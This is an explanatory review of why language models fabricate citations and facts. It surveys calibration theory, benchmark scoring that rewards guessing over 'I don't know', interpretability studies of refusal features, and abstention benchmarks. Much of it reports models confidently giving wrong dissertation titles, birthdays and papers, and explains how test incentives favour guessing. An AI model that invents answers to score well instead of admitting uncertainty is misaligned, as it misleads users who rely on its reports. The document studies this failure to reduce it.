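A test of whether paywalls matter could start from the method Shen, Zhao and Zhu (2026) used in *LLM-Metrics*. They gave 17 models multiple-choice questions about the titles, authors, methods and venues of 549 computer-science papers, sampled from a wide range of citation levels. They were measuring research impact, and computer science would be a poor choice for a test of access because so many of its papers are on arXiv. Multiple choice also lets a model score well by guessing. A better test would ask open questions, let the model answer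 "I don't know", and count those answers separately from wrong ones.

The questions should cover different parts of a paper, since a paywall hides some of them and not others.

| Question | If missing full text is the main cause | If repetition matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the paper, and where did it appear? | More wrong answers about closed papers | No difference |
| What was the main finding, as given in the abstract? | More wrong answers about closed papers | No difference |
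| What was a secondary result, given only in the full text? | More wrong answers about closed papers | Few correct answers about either |

The papers would need to be fairly well known, ideally with several hundred to a few thousand citations. Zhong and colleagues found that over 90% of the names models gave for papers with 64 or fewer citations were wrong, so a paywall could raise the error rate for such papers only slightly. If models answered about half the questions correctly, the test would need around 1,600 papers in each group to have a good chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points.

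A closed paper in the test should have no free copy anywhere, either as a preprint or in a university repository, and someone would have to check this by hand. Even then, a developer might have obtained the paper through a licence or a shadow library. Testing an open model such as OLMo would help, because researchers can search its training data for the full text.

Open and paywalled papers matched on citations could still differ in how often their records appear in training data, because people may discuss open papers more in blogs and news articles. A publisher could largely solve this problem by taking a set of older paywalled articles and making a randomly chosen half free. Researchers could then question models trained before and after the change, and see whether answers improved more for the newly opened articles than for the ones that stayed closed.

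## How training rewards a plausible guess

Premise 4 of the coverage explanation does not explain why a model that lacks a fact invents one. According to the guessing explanation, the causes are pretraining and the tests that developers use afterwards.

### What pretraining measures

During pretraining, the developer scores the model on the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The usual score is a loss called cross-entropy:

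loss = −ln(probability given to the actual next token)

A probability of 100% gives a loss of zero, and the loss grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. Training adjusts the parameters to lower the average loss over the corpus.

The loss varies widely within a single reference. One example is the article on retrieval by Lewis and colleagues, which GPT-4.1 cited incorrectly in Niimi's test. The probabilities below are made up to illustrate a model that has trained on thousands of machine-learning references but retains little about this one.

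| Next piece of the reference | Probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| "Neural", after "Advances in" | 90% | 0.1 |
| "Information Processing Systems", after "Neural" | 99% | 0.01 |
| "2020", as the year | 15% | 1.9 |
| "Retrieval", as the first word of the title | 1% | 4.6 |
| "9459", as the first page | 0.01% | 9.2 |

The format and the name of the proceedings recur often, so a model soon learns to predict them almost perfectly. But it can't work out from the topic, authors or year that the article starts on page 9459. Unless it has memorized that number, the best it can do is spread its probability over thousands of plausible ones.

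Spreading probability across plausible answers in this way lowers the average loss. Suppose a paper might have appeared in any of four journals, and the training data give no reason to prefer one. A model that gives each journal 25% has an average loss of 1.39. A model that gives one journal 97% and the others 1% each has an average loss of 3.46, because its loss is very high when the paper appeared in one of the other three.

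The reader never sees these probabilities. The software has to pick a token, so it prints one journal, which looks the same as a journal to which the model gave a 99% probability. In this example, the printed journal will be wrong three times out of four. Always taking the most likely token would not help, because the software would still print one of the four journals. GPT-4.1 gave the wrong page numbers for the Lewis article, 945–963, but they begin with the first three digits of the real ones, so the model may have combined a fragment of the real record with a plausible completion.

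Pretraining gives "I don't know" almost no probability in a reference list because authors do not write it there. Kalai and Vempala (2023) similarly note in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that a sentence is unlikely to break off with an admission of ignorance if the training data contain no such retractions.

In Kalai and Vempala's theory, language models make false statements mainly because they match the distribution of their training text. Some of the library pages described earlier instead blame word-by-word prediction, which Kalai and Vempala think is mostly a distraction. The probability of a document is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so predicting tokens well and predicting whole documents well are mathematically the same task. They do allow that a model with limited computing power might start a sentence that it cannot finish truthfully.

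### Why an accurate predictor states falsehoods

Adam Kalai, now at OpenAI, and Santosh Vempala, of Georgia Tech, start from the idea of calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which they forecast a 30% chance of rain. Similarly, Kalai and Vempala call a language model calibrated if the statements it generates with a given probability are, on average, equally common in real text.

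A calibrated text generator is like a forecaster who announces rain on a random 30% of the days with a 30% chance of rain, without ever giving the percentage. On those days, the forecaster predicts rain about as often as it falls, but most of the rain predictions are wrong.

The theory concerns arbitrary facts, which nobody can work out from other facts. Their example is that someone called Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday. Arithmetic follows rules that a model can learn, so there is no statistical reason for it to get sums wrong. Kalai and Vempala use the word "factoid" for any plausible statement of the arbitrary kind, true or false, and make these assumptions:

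- The training documents are independent samples from a world that does not change, and each contains at most one factoid.
- Every factoid in the training data is true.
- False factoids vastly outnumber true ones.
- Once training is over, all the unseen factoids are equally likely to be true. (A looser version lets them differ within limits.)

If a fifth of the factoids in any new batch of text are missing from the training data, then about a fifth of the factoids a calibrated model generates must be missing from it too. The model cannot distinguish the true unseen factoids from the false ones, and the false ones far outnumber the true, so nearly all of that fifth will be false.

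Kalai and Vempala estimate how much is unseen with a method that I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. The chance that the next observation is something new is roughly the share of past observations that occurred only once. If a birdwatcher has recorded 100 birds, and 20 of them belonged to species seen only once, the next bird has about a 20% chance of belonging to a new species.

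The result is a lower limit on how often the model states falsehoods, which holds with at least 99% probability:

hallucination rate ≥ share of factoids seen exactly once − miscalibration − 300 × (true factoids ÷ false factoids) − 7/√n

Here n is the number of training documents, and miscalibration measures how far the model is from being calibrated.

### Telling valid statements from invalid ones

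In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) extend the theory to models that respond to prompts and can say "I don't know". They compare generating text with the seemingly easier task of judging whether a given statement is valid. In their version of this task, half the examples are valid statements from the training distribution and half are errors chosen at random.

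Any language model can do this task if someone sets a threshold. The model counts a statement as valid if it gives the statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that the model's error rate when generating text is tied to its performance as a judge:

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − (number of valid statements ÷ |E|) − δ

The last term, δ, is a simple measure of miscalibration. It is the difference between the share of statements above the threshold in the model's output and the share in real text.

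Suppose a person's birthday never appears in the training data, so the model gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. There are 364 wrong dates, so the threshold is 1/364. Every date falls just below it and is classified as invalid. That is correct for the wrong dates but not for the true one, and since true statements make up half of the test, half of the examples are misclassified. The lower limit on the model's error rate is twice that half minus 1/364, or 99.7%. A model that names a date at random is wrong 364 times out of 365, which is also 99.7%.

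Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

Some errors in Kalai and colleagues' framework have causes other than missing facts. DeepSeek-V3 also said that "DEEPSEEK" contains two or three Ds, while DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, spelled out the word and correctly counted one. The researchers assume the two models had similar training data and conclude that DeepSeek-V3 was a worse model for the task.

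Their argument works only if δ is small, and they give a reason to expect this after pretraining. Suppose the statements above the threshold make up 40% of real text but only 30% of the model's output. Raising the probabilities of all those statements would lower the loss, so training will tend to raise them if the model is flexible enough.

### 2,000 singletons in 10,000 statements

For arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues derive a more specific limit. They call a question a singleton if the training data answer it exactly once, ignoring any replies of "I don't know". The singleton rate is the number of singletons divided by N, the number of training examples. They assume that each question has one right answer, chosen at random and independently of all the others. Then, with at least 99% probability:

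error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

In this formula, |E| is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has.

The theorem sets a calibrated model's minimum error rate at the singleton rate minus a few terms, one of which shrinks as the number of training statements, N, grows. If 2,000 of 10,000 training statements about birthdays concern people whose birthday appears only once, the singleton rate is 20%. But the N term is 90 percentage points, so the theorem gives no useful minimum. With a billion statements and 200 million singletons, the N term is only half a point. The term for the 364 wrong dates subtracts another half point, so a perfectly calibrated model must get at least about 19% of birthdays wrong.

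The 2023 formula works better with small samples but is useless for birthdays, because 300 divided by 364 is 82%. It suits references better, since plausible false references vastly outnumber real ones. If the 10,000 statements were references, the formula would give a limit of about 13%.

The 20% is a share of statements, not of people. If the other 8,000 statements repeat the birthdays of 80 celebrities 100 times each, then 96% of the people are singletons but the rate is still 20%. The error rate also weights each question by how often it comes up in text like the training data, so a user who asks mostly about obscure people will see a much higher error rate than the formula gives.

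The singletons are only a measure of how much is missing from the training data, not a list of the facts the model gets wrong. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a revised version of the paper, appeared in *Nature* in April 2026. Its supplement describes a calibrated model that memorises every answer it has seen, even once, and guesses only when the training data never gave one. This model's error rate is at most about the singleton rate, so nobody could prove that calibrated models in general must have a much higher error rate. All of its errors concern facts absent from the training data. Real models also forget facts that they have seen once, which adds errors.

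*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) tested the relationship in controlled simulations. The hallucination rate started near zero and rose roughly in proportion to the share of facts that appeared only once in the training data. This supports the theory in the kind of setting it describes, with artificial data and clear-cut facts.

### Whether the theory covers references

Kalai and Vempala doubt that their result explains fabricated references. Authors and institutions advertise their publications, so even a paper that nobody cites tends to appear on CVs, institutional web pages and several online indexes. If most records occur more than once, few are missing, and calibration does not make invented titles statistically necessary. They suggest that limited model capacity may be the cause instead, because the parameters have to store so much else.

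This is a serious qualification because made-up references are the best-known kind of invented academic content. But it depends on those CVs and indexes reaching the training data. Kalai and Vempala note that developers work hard to remove duplicates, and some developers also strip out reference lists, as described earlier, so an obscure paper's record could end up in the corpus once or not at all. The qualification is also weaker for page numbers and DOIs, which appear in fewer places than titles do.

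The 2025 paper nevertheless uses a bibliographic question as one of its main examples. Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots without web search for the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation.

| Source | Title | University and year |
|---|---|---|
| Correct record | "Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning" | Carnegie Mellon, 2001 |
| GPT-4o | "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning" | Carnegie Mellon, 2002 |
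| DeepSeek-R1 | "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning" | Harvard, 2005 |
| Llama 4 Scout | "Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Playing Games" | MIT, 2007 |

GPT-4o got the university right and missed the year by one, and the title it gave has the right subject and ends with the same three words as the real one. All three titles would suit a computer scientist with Kalai's interests. This shows that titles are not completely arbitrary, although the theory assumes they are. A model can work out much of a title from the author's field, but not the exact wording.

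A paywall is unlikely to explain these mistakes, because universities list dissertations in public library catalogues whether or not the text is free to read. Kalai and colleagues do not report how often the correct title appeared in the models' training data, so the example does not show whether it was absent, rare or merely not recalled.

The theory fits invented findings and quotations better, since the details in an article's full text often appear only once in the training data. Kalai and Vempala point out that in many real collections, the share of items that occur exactly once stays about the same as the collection grows. Adding every paywalled article would therefore supply many missing results, but also add many that appear only once. The model would be trained on more sentences that report a specific percentage or sample size, but would still lack the figures for every study outside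 its training data.

### What the theory shares with the coverage explanation

In the idealised setting, gaps in training data largely explain which facts a model gets wrong. The theorems predict errors on facts missing from the training data, and adding text that states those facts would remove the errors.

More text helps only as far as it reduces the share of facts missing from the corpus. *Innovation* (2026), a theoretical paper that restates the 2023 results, explains why this is easy to miss. Under the weaker of Kalai and Vempala's assumptions, the lower limit on hallucination disappears once the corpus is large enough, which might suggest that a developer could avoid hallucination just by collecting more text. Under the stronger assumption that unseen facts are also equally common in real text, the limit no longer depends directly on the size of the corpus, and a calibrated model's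 hallucination rate roughly equals the share of missing facts.

The explanations differ on why a missing fact leads to a false statement. In the theory, the model produces errors even though its training data contain none, because matching real text requires it to produce new statements of the same kind. Adding "I don't know" to the data does not solve the problem. In the 2025 version, a calibrated model learns how often writers decline to answer a question, which may be unrelated to whether the model has the answer.

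The theory also applies regardless of why a fact is missing from the training data. The tuna sandwich example, for instance, involves no paywall. A paywall contributes to the errors only when a fact appears nowhere outside it.

### Why guessing survives later training

Post-training could, in principle, teach a model to leave blanks instead of guessing. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this, because most of them give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A guess with a 30% chance of being right scores 0.3 points on average, and even a guess with a much smaller chance scores better on average than abstaining. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a blog post about the research, gives the example of a birthday, which a random guess has a 1-in-365 chance of getting right.

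The 2025 paper examined ten popular benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. Nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for declining to answer. The tenth, WildBench, uses a 10-point scale, but its rubric may still score "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains invented details.

These tests can affect a model even if its developer doesn't train it on them, because companies use the scores to choose between models, datasets and training methods. A method that makes a model more cautious can therefore seem to make it worse. In the *Nature* version, Kalai and colleagues compare two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. They found that o4-mini scores slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, but it answers nearly every question and gets more than three-quarters of them wrong. GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors because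 it often abstains.

Their remedy is to penalise wrong answers and to state the penalty in the question. They set a confidence level t, give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for "I don't know", and deduct t/(1 − t) points for an error. If an answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero only when p is greater than t. With t at 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The 2025 paper mistakenly gives this penalty as 2, and the *Nature* version gives the correct figure.) Suppose a model has a 30% chance of giving the right volume number for an article. Guessing has an expected score of 0.3 − 0.7 × 3, or −1.8, so the model should leave the field empty and score 0.

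| Confidence level t | Penalty for an error | Guess with a 30% chance | Guess with an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary accuracy) | 0 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −1.8 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −6.0 | −1.0 |

The *Nature* version also describes the rule as a reward. With t at 0.75, abstaining earns three-quarters of a point and an error earns nothing. This scoring leads to the same choices and may be easier to understand.

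Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea. The SAT, an American university admissions test, used to have them, and several Indian entrance exams have too. The new part of the proposal is to tell the model about the penalty and apply it to the main benchmarks, instead of creating more specialised hallucination tests that few developers report.

### Whether the theory applies to chatbots

The statistical limit need not hold for a finished chatbot, because it applies to calibrated models and post-training can make a model less calibrated. Kalai and colleagues accept this, and object to the common claim that hallucination is inevitable. A program with a database of answers and a calculator would never hallucinate if it answered a fixed set of questions and said "I don't know" to everything else, though it would be a poor model of ordinary text.

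Commercial chatbots still guess, though. For the *Nature* version, Kalai and colleagues asked ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek what "PGGB" stands for, and each gave a different, specific and wrong answer. The pretraining theory can explain how the tendency to guess arises, but the argument about scoring is needed to explain why it persists.

That argument has less direct evidence behind it. Most of the ten benchmarks test multiple-choice questions, mathematics, programming or following instructions, and none tests references. Kalai and colleagues have to assume that a habit rewarded on exam questions carries over to a request for a reading list. This is plausible, but a direct test would be to train two otherwise identical models under different scoring rules and then ask both for references. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk about the 2025 paper, Vempala describes that work as "entirely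 theoretical".

The paper, three of whose four authors worked at OpenAI, places much of the blame on benchmarks that the whole industry shares. But each company decides what to reward in post-training. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though its accuracy on SimpleQA was slightly below that of o4-mini, so a company can evidently resist the pressure from leaderboards.

### Whether calibration is the right assumption

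The evidence that pretrained models are calibrated comes mainly from tasks such as multiple-choice questions. OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated on these before reinforcement learning, a form of post-training, and less so afterwards. Kalai and Vempala acknowledge that their theorem requires a different kind of calibration, over whole statements, which would take too much computation to measure for many models. They also warn that real text is more complicated than their model of it, and that some of the complications, such as several facts in one document, might lower the minimum rate of hallucination.

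The 2025 version relies on a weaker condition, since its δ compares the model with real text at only one threshold. But the argument that training makes δ small assumes that the model can rescale its probabilities and that training has reached a point where rescaling them would not lower the loss. These assumptions are reasonable for large models, but not certain.

If calibration causes false statements, then deliberately making a model less calibrated should reduce them. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* tested this by giving extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6% of its small corpus. Miscalibration rose, and in some cases the hallucination rate halved. The extra weight added no new facts, so at least in this artificial setting, the rate could fall even though the training data had the same gaps.

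The drawback is that the model no longer reflects the full variety of the text. Other theoretical work cited in the 2025 paper finds a similar trade-off. For broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training data will either produce invalid statements or fail to produce the full range of valid ones.

Losing this kind of calibration may be acceptable in an assistant. The *Nature* version says that a well-aligned model should be poorly calibrated in this sense, because it should not generate falsehoods as often as its own uncertainty would imply. It can still use accurate estimates of how likely its answers are to be right, just as the forecaster in the earlier comparison can keep estimating the chance of rain without announcing rain at random.

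### Whether new scoring would be enough

Changing the scores would remove a reason to guess, but a model also needs a way to recognise a weak answer. The *Nature* version tests a simple method with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice, then judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they did not.

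This check reduced wrong answers for all four models, but it also reduced right ones, because a model sometimes answered correctly the first time and differently the second. On an ordinary accuracy test, adding the check would make a model look worse. Kalai and colleagues report that stating the scoring rule in the prompt makes the check more attractive, and that GPT-5-mini overtakes o4-mini under this scoring. The study changes the prompts and the scoring but not how the models were trained, so it is better evidence that the incentives work in theory than of what developers would do.

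Search should reduce a model's need to guess, but it does not remove the incentive. If the search finds nothing useful, ordinary scoring still favours an invented answer over no answer.

Some models abstain when instructed to, without any change in training. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) tested this on 50 items. With only an instruction to abstain when the evidence was inadequate, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini never answered a question they should have declined, but they also declined 10% of the questions they could have answered. The older GPT-3.5 Turbo still answered 6% of the time when it should have abstained.

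Niimi's instruction to leave a field empty if unsure worked much less well. This may be because the 50-item test required the model to detect that evidence was absent or contradictory, while Niimi's required it to determine whether its own parameters contained a particular record.

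## Whether a model can tell that it does not know a source

A model can reliably leave a field empty when it lacks a record only if its computation differs between records it has stored and records it lacks. If the computation does differ and the model answers anyway, missing data cannot be the whole explanation, because developers could have trained the model to use that difference to abstain. Some researchers have looked for the difference inside models. Others have asked a model the same question several times and compared the answers.

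### Components that respond to familiar names

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. They took basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata and tested the models on facts about each. They labelled a name "known" if the model got at least two facts right and "unknown" if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest.

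They then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's hidden states into many components, each active on only some text. A few components were active almost only on known names, and a few others almost only on unknown ones, for all four kinds of name. One of the unknown-name components responded to "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and a made-up Beatles song, "Turquoise Submarine". The researchers also tested the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training cutoff, and the unknown-name components were active more often on these, as expected.

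The components also affect what the model writes. When the researchers strengthened the unknown-name component in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, the model declined almost every question about unknown names. When they removed the component from the model's parameters, it refused much less often. Strengthening the known-name component reduced refusals only slightly, but it made the model invent an answer about Wilson Brown, a basketball player who does not exist. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

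Ferrando and colleagues found these components in the base model, which has had only pretraining, but the same components also influence refusals in the chat model. So the sign seems to develop during pretraining, when nothing rewards the model for abstaining, and post-training then connects it to replies such as "I don't know". If so, developers only need to make better use of a sign the model already has.

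### The default refusal in Claude 3.5 Haiku

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) describes a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that the researchers' employer, Anthropic, released in October 2024. The researchers built a more interpretable copy of the model from components called features and traced how these features influenced one another. They then tested the results by strengthening or weakening features in the real model.

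Lindsey and colleagues tested a model with an invented name, Michael Batkin. When they entered "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" as plain text, the model continued with "pickleball". When they asked the assistant the same thing as a user's question, its response was an apology and a statement that it could find no record of him.

1. The chat format activates "can't answer" features, which push the model towards an apology. Refusal is therefore the default.
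2. A person's name activates "unknown name" features, which strengthen the "can't answer" features.
3. If the name is familiar, such as Michael Jordan, features for that person activate "known entity" and "known answer" features.
4. These suppress the "unknown name" and "can't answer" features, and the model gives an answer.

With Batkin, the process stops after step 2. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features, the model gave a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they weakened those features in the question about Jordan, the model sometimes gave answers such as "Underspecified" instead of "Basketball".

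The researchers then used the same method to study an invented claim about a paper. Asked to name one paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude 3.5 Haiku gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks". The paper is real and famous, but Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton wrote it. Asked the same question about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher who worked on the study, the model replied that it could not confidently name a paper.

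Several features that had suppressed refusal for Jordan were also active for Karpathy, though more weakly. When the researchers weakened them substantially, the "can't answer" features became stronger and the model eventually declined to answer. When they instead activated the "known answer" features for Batson, the model invented a paper. They interpret these results to mean that Karpathy's name was familiar enough to switch off the refusal, even though the model could not name a paper he had written.

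The ImageNet paper is free to read and its citation details appear in a great many reference lists, so a paywall does not explain this error. The model may have had the information but confused two similar titles, since Karpathy co-wrote "ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge" with many others. GPT-4.1 seems to have made the same kind of mistake with the Goodfellow papers.

The evidence for this circuit is limited. It comes from a few examples in one model, and Lindsey and colleagues say that their tracing method gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they try. They had to change the features far beyond their normal range. Contrary to their prediction, activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan. They conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism. Still, the interventions in the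 Karpathy and Batson examples changed whether the model invented a paper, even though nothing was added to its training data.

### Asking for the authors three times

Users of commercial models cannot inspect hidden states, but they can ask a question more than once and compare the answers. In *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) borrowed this idea from detectives, who interview witnesses separately to see whether their accounts agree.

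The researchers chose 200 computer-science topics at random and had each of six models list the titles of five existing references on each topic. They counted a title as invented if a Bing search for the exact title found nothing. Four computer scientists checked 100 of GPT-4's titles by hand, and each agreed with Bing on at least 99. By this measure, GPT-4 invented 46.8% of its titles, ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) 59.6%, and the largest Llama 2 model 66.2%.

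The researchers then asked each model about the titles it had generated. They asked directly whether each reference existed, using three wordings ten times each, and counted how often the answer was yes. They also tested the model indirectly by asking who wrote the reference in three separate sessions, then having the same model estimate how much the lists of authors overlapped. For "Communication Complexity and Applications: A Survey", one model listed Ran Gelles, Ankur Moitra and Amit Sahai in one session and Anup Rao and Amir Yehudayoff in another. The two lists share no names, which suggests that the model has no stable record of the title.

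For GPT-4, the indirect questions separated real titles from invented ones with an AUROC of 87.8%, where 50% is chance. The simplest direct question did about as well, at 88.7%. Indirect questions worked better than direct ones for ChatGPT and the largest Llama 2 model, and combining the two worked best for every model. Neither kind of question worked well for the smaller Llama models.

At an AUROC of 88%, a suitable cut-off would remove about 80% of GPT-4's invented titles but also about 20% of its real ones, assuming the scores for both groups follow bell curves of equal width.

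| GPT-4's 1,000 titles | Real | Invented | Share invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| As generated | 532 | 468 | 47% |
| After the check (estimate) | 426 | 94 | 18% |

Agrawal and colleagues conclude that invented references are not entirely a training problem, because changing how the same model generates answers can reduce them. This is fair, but the inconsistent answers also suggest that information is missing. The model lacks a stable record of the title but still produces it during ordinary generation.

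The check fails when an invented title resembles a real one. GPT-4 made up "Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making", and in all three sessions it named Hillier and Lieberman, who wrote the real *Introduction to Operations Research*. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), a survey, describes this as a general weakness of consistency checks, which miss errors that a model makes confidently. The check may also flag a real work as invented if the model has stored its title but not its authors. That would be a serious problem with obscure papers, whose authors the models in Zhong and colleagues' study almost never got right. The 2023 test gives little idea of how serious, because the models chose the titles themselves and probably chose well-known works.

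These figures are now dated, and nobody seems to have published the same test on current models. The closest later result is the *Nature* study described in the previous section, in which comparing two answers reduced errors in four newer models, but that study used short factual questions rather than references.

*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* reports a classifier that detects invented references from their bibliographic text alone, with an AUROC of 87.6%, or 83.4% on models left out of its training. It relies mainly on the number of authors, which is lower in invented references (1.81 on average). The result may be partly circular, because the audit also used authors to decide which references were real. Even if the classifier works, that does not show that the model that wrote the reference has any internal sign of the error.

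### How often current models abstain

Newer benchmarks count declined questions separately from wrong answers. The largest is *AA-Omniscience* (2025), from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. It has 6,000 questions in business, law, health, software engineering, the sciences and the humanities. The score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so it runs from −100 to 100, and declining to answer counts as zero.

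The company also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model did not get right, rather than among all questions. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* gives a rate of 88% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which means that the model rarely declined to answer when it lacked the right answer. It still answered more than half of the questions correctly.

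The percentages of wrong and blank answers below are calculated from the published scores, so rounding may put them off by a point or two. The first three rows use the original questions. The last two use Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, an October 2026 version without the questions that had become too easy.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 56% | 40% | 4% |
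| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 55% | 22% | 23% |
| GPT-5.5, highest reasoning setting | 57% | 37% | 6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, highest effort | 68% | 22% | 10% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% |

The most informative comparison is between the two Gemini 3 models. According to Artificial Analysis, their accuracy differs by only one point, but the net score rose from 16 to 33. The later model gave slightly over half as many wrong answers and left far more questions unanswered. The guessing explanation predicts this result if a developer rewards abstention without adding knowledge. The comparison is not a controlled experiment, because Google may also have changed the training data, and two models with the same accuracy may have stored different facts.

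Among the newest models, Claude Fable 5.1 answers more questions correctly than Gemini 4 Carbon but gives over four times as many wrong answers. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate on the new version, at 4%. But its net score is outside the top three, so it can have answered at most about 48% of the questions correctly and must have left around half blank or only partly answered.

MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest hallucination rate, 1%, on an earlier leaderboard from Artificial Analysis. Its name suggests that it has only about a billion parameters, so it can store very little, yet it almost never gave a false answer when it did not know the correct one. This contradicts premise 4 of the coverage explanation, that a model invents what it does not know. The model may decline nearly every question, including some it could have answered, so the low rate does not make it useful.

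Anthropic reports results in the same form in its system cards, which are documents developers publish about a model's abilities and risks. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of a card from April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview answered 60.1% of the questions on an internal test called 100Q-Hard correctly without search, was unsure on 12.9%, and got the remaining 27% wrong. It therefore gave a false answer about twice as often as it abstained. The older Claude Opus 4.6 got 41% right.

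None of these tests includes a request for references. A model that declines a hard question about tax law may still supply five plausible titles when a user asks for a reading list, because the model can always list something and the user has not asked about a particular work. In Naser's audit, the failure rate for references fell by 33.9% between the two generations of OpenAI models and rose by 8.0% between Anthropic's. Abstention may explain part of the fall, since OpenAI's GPT-5-mini gave few references from memory, but Naser did not score blanks separately.

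### Familiar author, unfamiliar paper

A critic could accept all of this and argue that the signs show that an author is well known but give little information about the paper. On this view, the model answers because Karpathy's name is familiar, whether or not it has stored any of his papers.

Much of the evidence fits this objection. The known-name components in Gemma respond to a name before the model has produced an answer about it. Ferrando and colleagues defined known names by the facts the model got right. But a model usually gets more facts right about famous people, and the study did not separate fame from knowledge. The hidden-state test by Zhong and colleagues, which predicted citation counts, has the same limitation.

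Even a signal that reflects only how well known a paper is could prevent many inventions. Most papers have few citations, and models nearly always list the wrong authors for them. A model that abstained whenever a paper seemed this obscure would avoid most false author lists and lose few correct ones. The remaining errors would mostly involve better-known papers, which the signal would not flag.

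Ferrando and colleagues also looked for a sign linked to the answer itself. They compared questions that the chat version of an earlier model, Gemma 2B, answered correctly with those it answered wrongly, leaving out those it declined. One component tended to be more active just before wrong answers, with an AUROC of 73.2%. In ordinary text, it responds to statements about missing information, such as a report that a fire's cause is still under investigation. Under the same bell-curve assumption as before, a cut-off that caught two-thirds of the wrong answers would also block a third of the right ones. This is a weak sign, but it comes from a very small model. *Internal Flow Signatures for Self-Checking and Refinement in LLMs* (2026) instead trains a small program to predict hallucinations from a model's internal signals as it generates an answer.

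Asking a model whether it is sure does not solve the problem. When Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 2B whether it was sure it knew a given name, it leaned towards yes even for names it had got entirely wrong. The internal sign affected that answer only slightly, although it strongly affected whether the model declined to answer a factual question. A chatbot's confirmation of its own reference may therefore be a worse indication of whether it knows the source than its hidden states are.

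A sign that a model does not know a reference would ideally work separately for each field, because the model may have stored the title and first author but not the page numbers. *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026) takes a step in that direction by tracing invented fields to specific neurons, but a neuron that contributes to an error may not be a reliable warning of it. A good test would compare papers the model can attribute correctly with papers it can't, all by the same author and with similar citation counts, so that fame could not explain a difference in the sign between the two groups.

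## What happened when systems were given the literature

If models invent academic content because they lack the literature, giving it to them should make them invent less. Researchers have added papers to the training data, retrieved papers when a question is asked, given agents a university library login to search with, and looked up the correct bibliographic records.

A system that cannot reach a paper may omit it or invent something in its place. Suppose ten papers answer a question and a chatbot can reach only four of them. It could list only those four, or it could add six made-up ones. Access to the other six would improve both answers but would reduce invention only in the second.

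### Training on 48 million papers

Galactica, a family of models that Meta released in November 2022, comes fairly close to the thought experiment of adding scholarship to the training data. In *Galactica*, Taylor, Kardas and colleagues (2022) describe a corpus of 106 billion tokens drawn only from open-access sources, with 83% of the tokens coming from 48 million papers. The papers average about 1,800 tokens, less than a third of the average in SciLaD, so many were probably abstracts or extracts.

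Some developers strip out reference lists, but Galactica's training text kept citations. Where one paper cited another, the text gave the cited paper's title and an author's surname between two special markers. So a user can enter a sentence followed by the opening marker, and the model will generate a title and surname as a reference.

Taylor and colleagues tested this by asking models for the papers that introduced 644 machine learning methods and datasets, such as ResNet, and 110 concepts from other fields, such as the Breit-Wigner distribution. They also gave the models 1,869 passages from arXiv papers, each cut off just before a citation.

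| Parameters | Machine-learning concepts | Other concepts | Citations in arXiv papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 7.0% | 6.4% | 7.1% |
| 1.3 billion | 18.5% | 45.5% | 15.9% |
| 6.7 billion | 32.0% | 60.0% | 23.0% |
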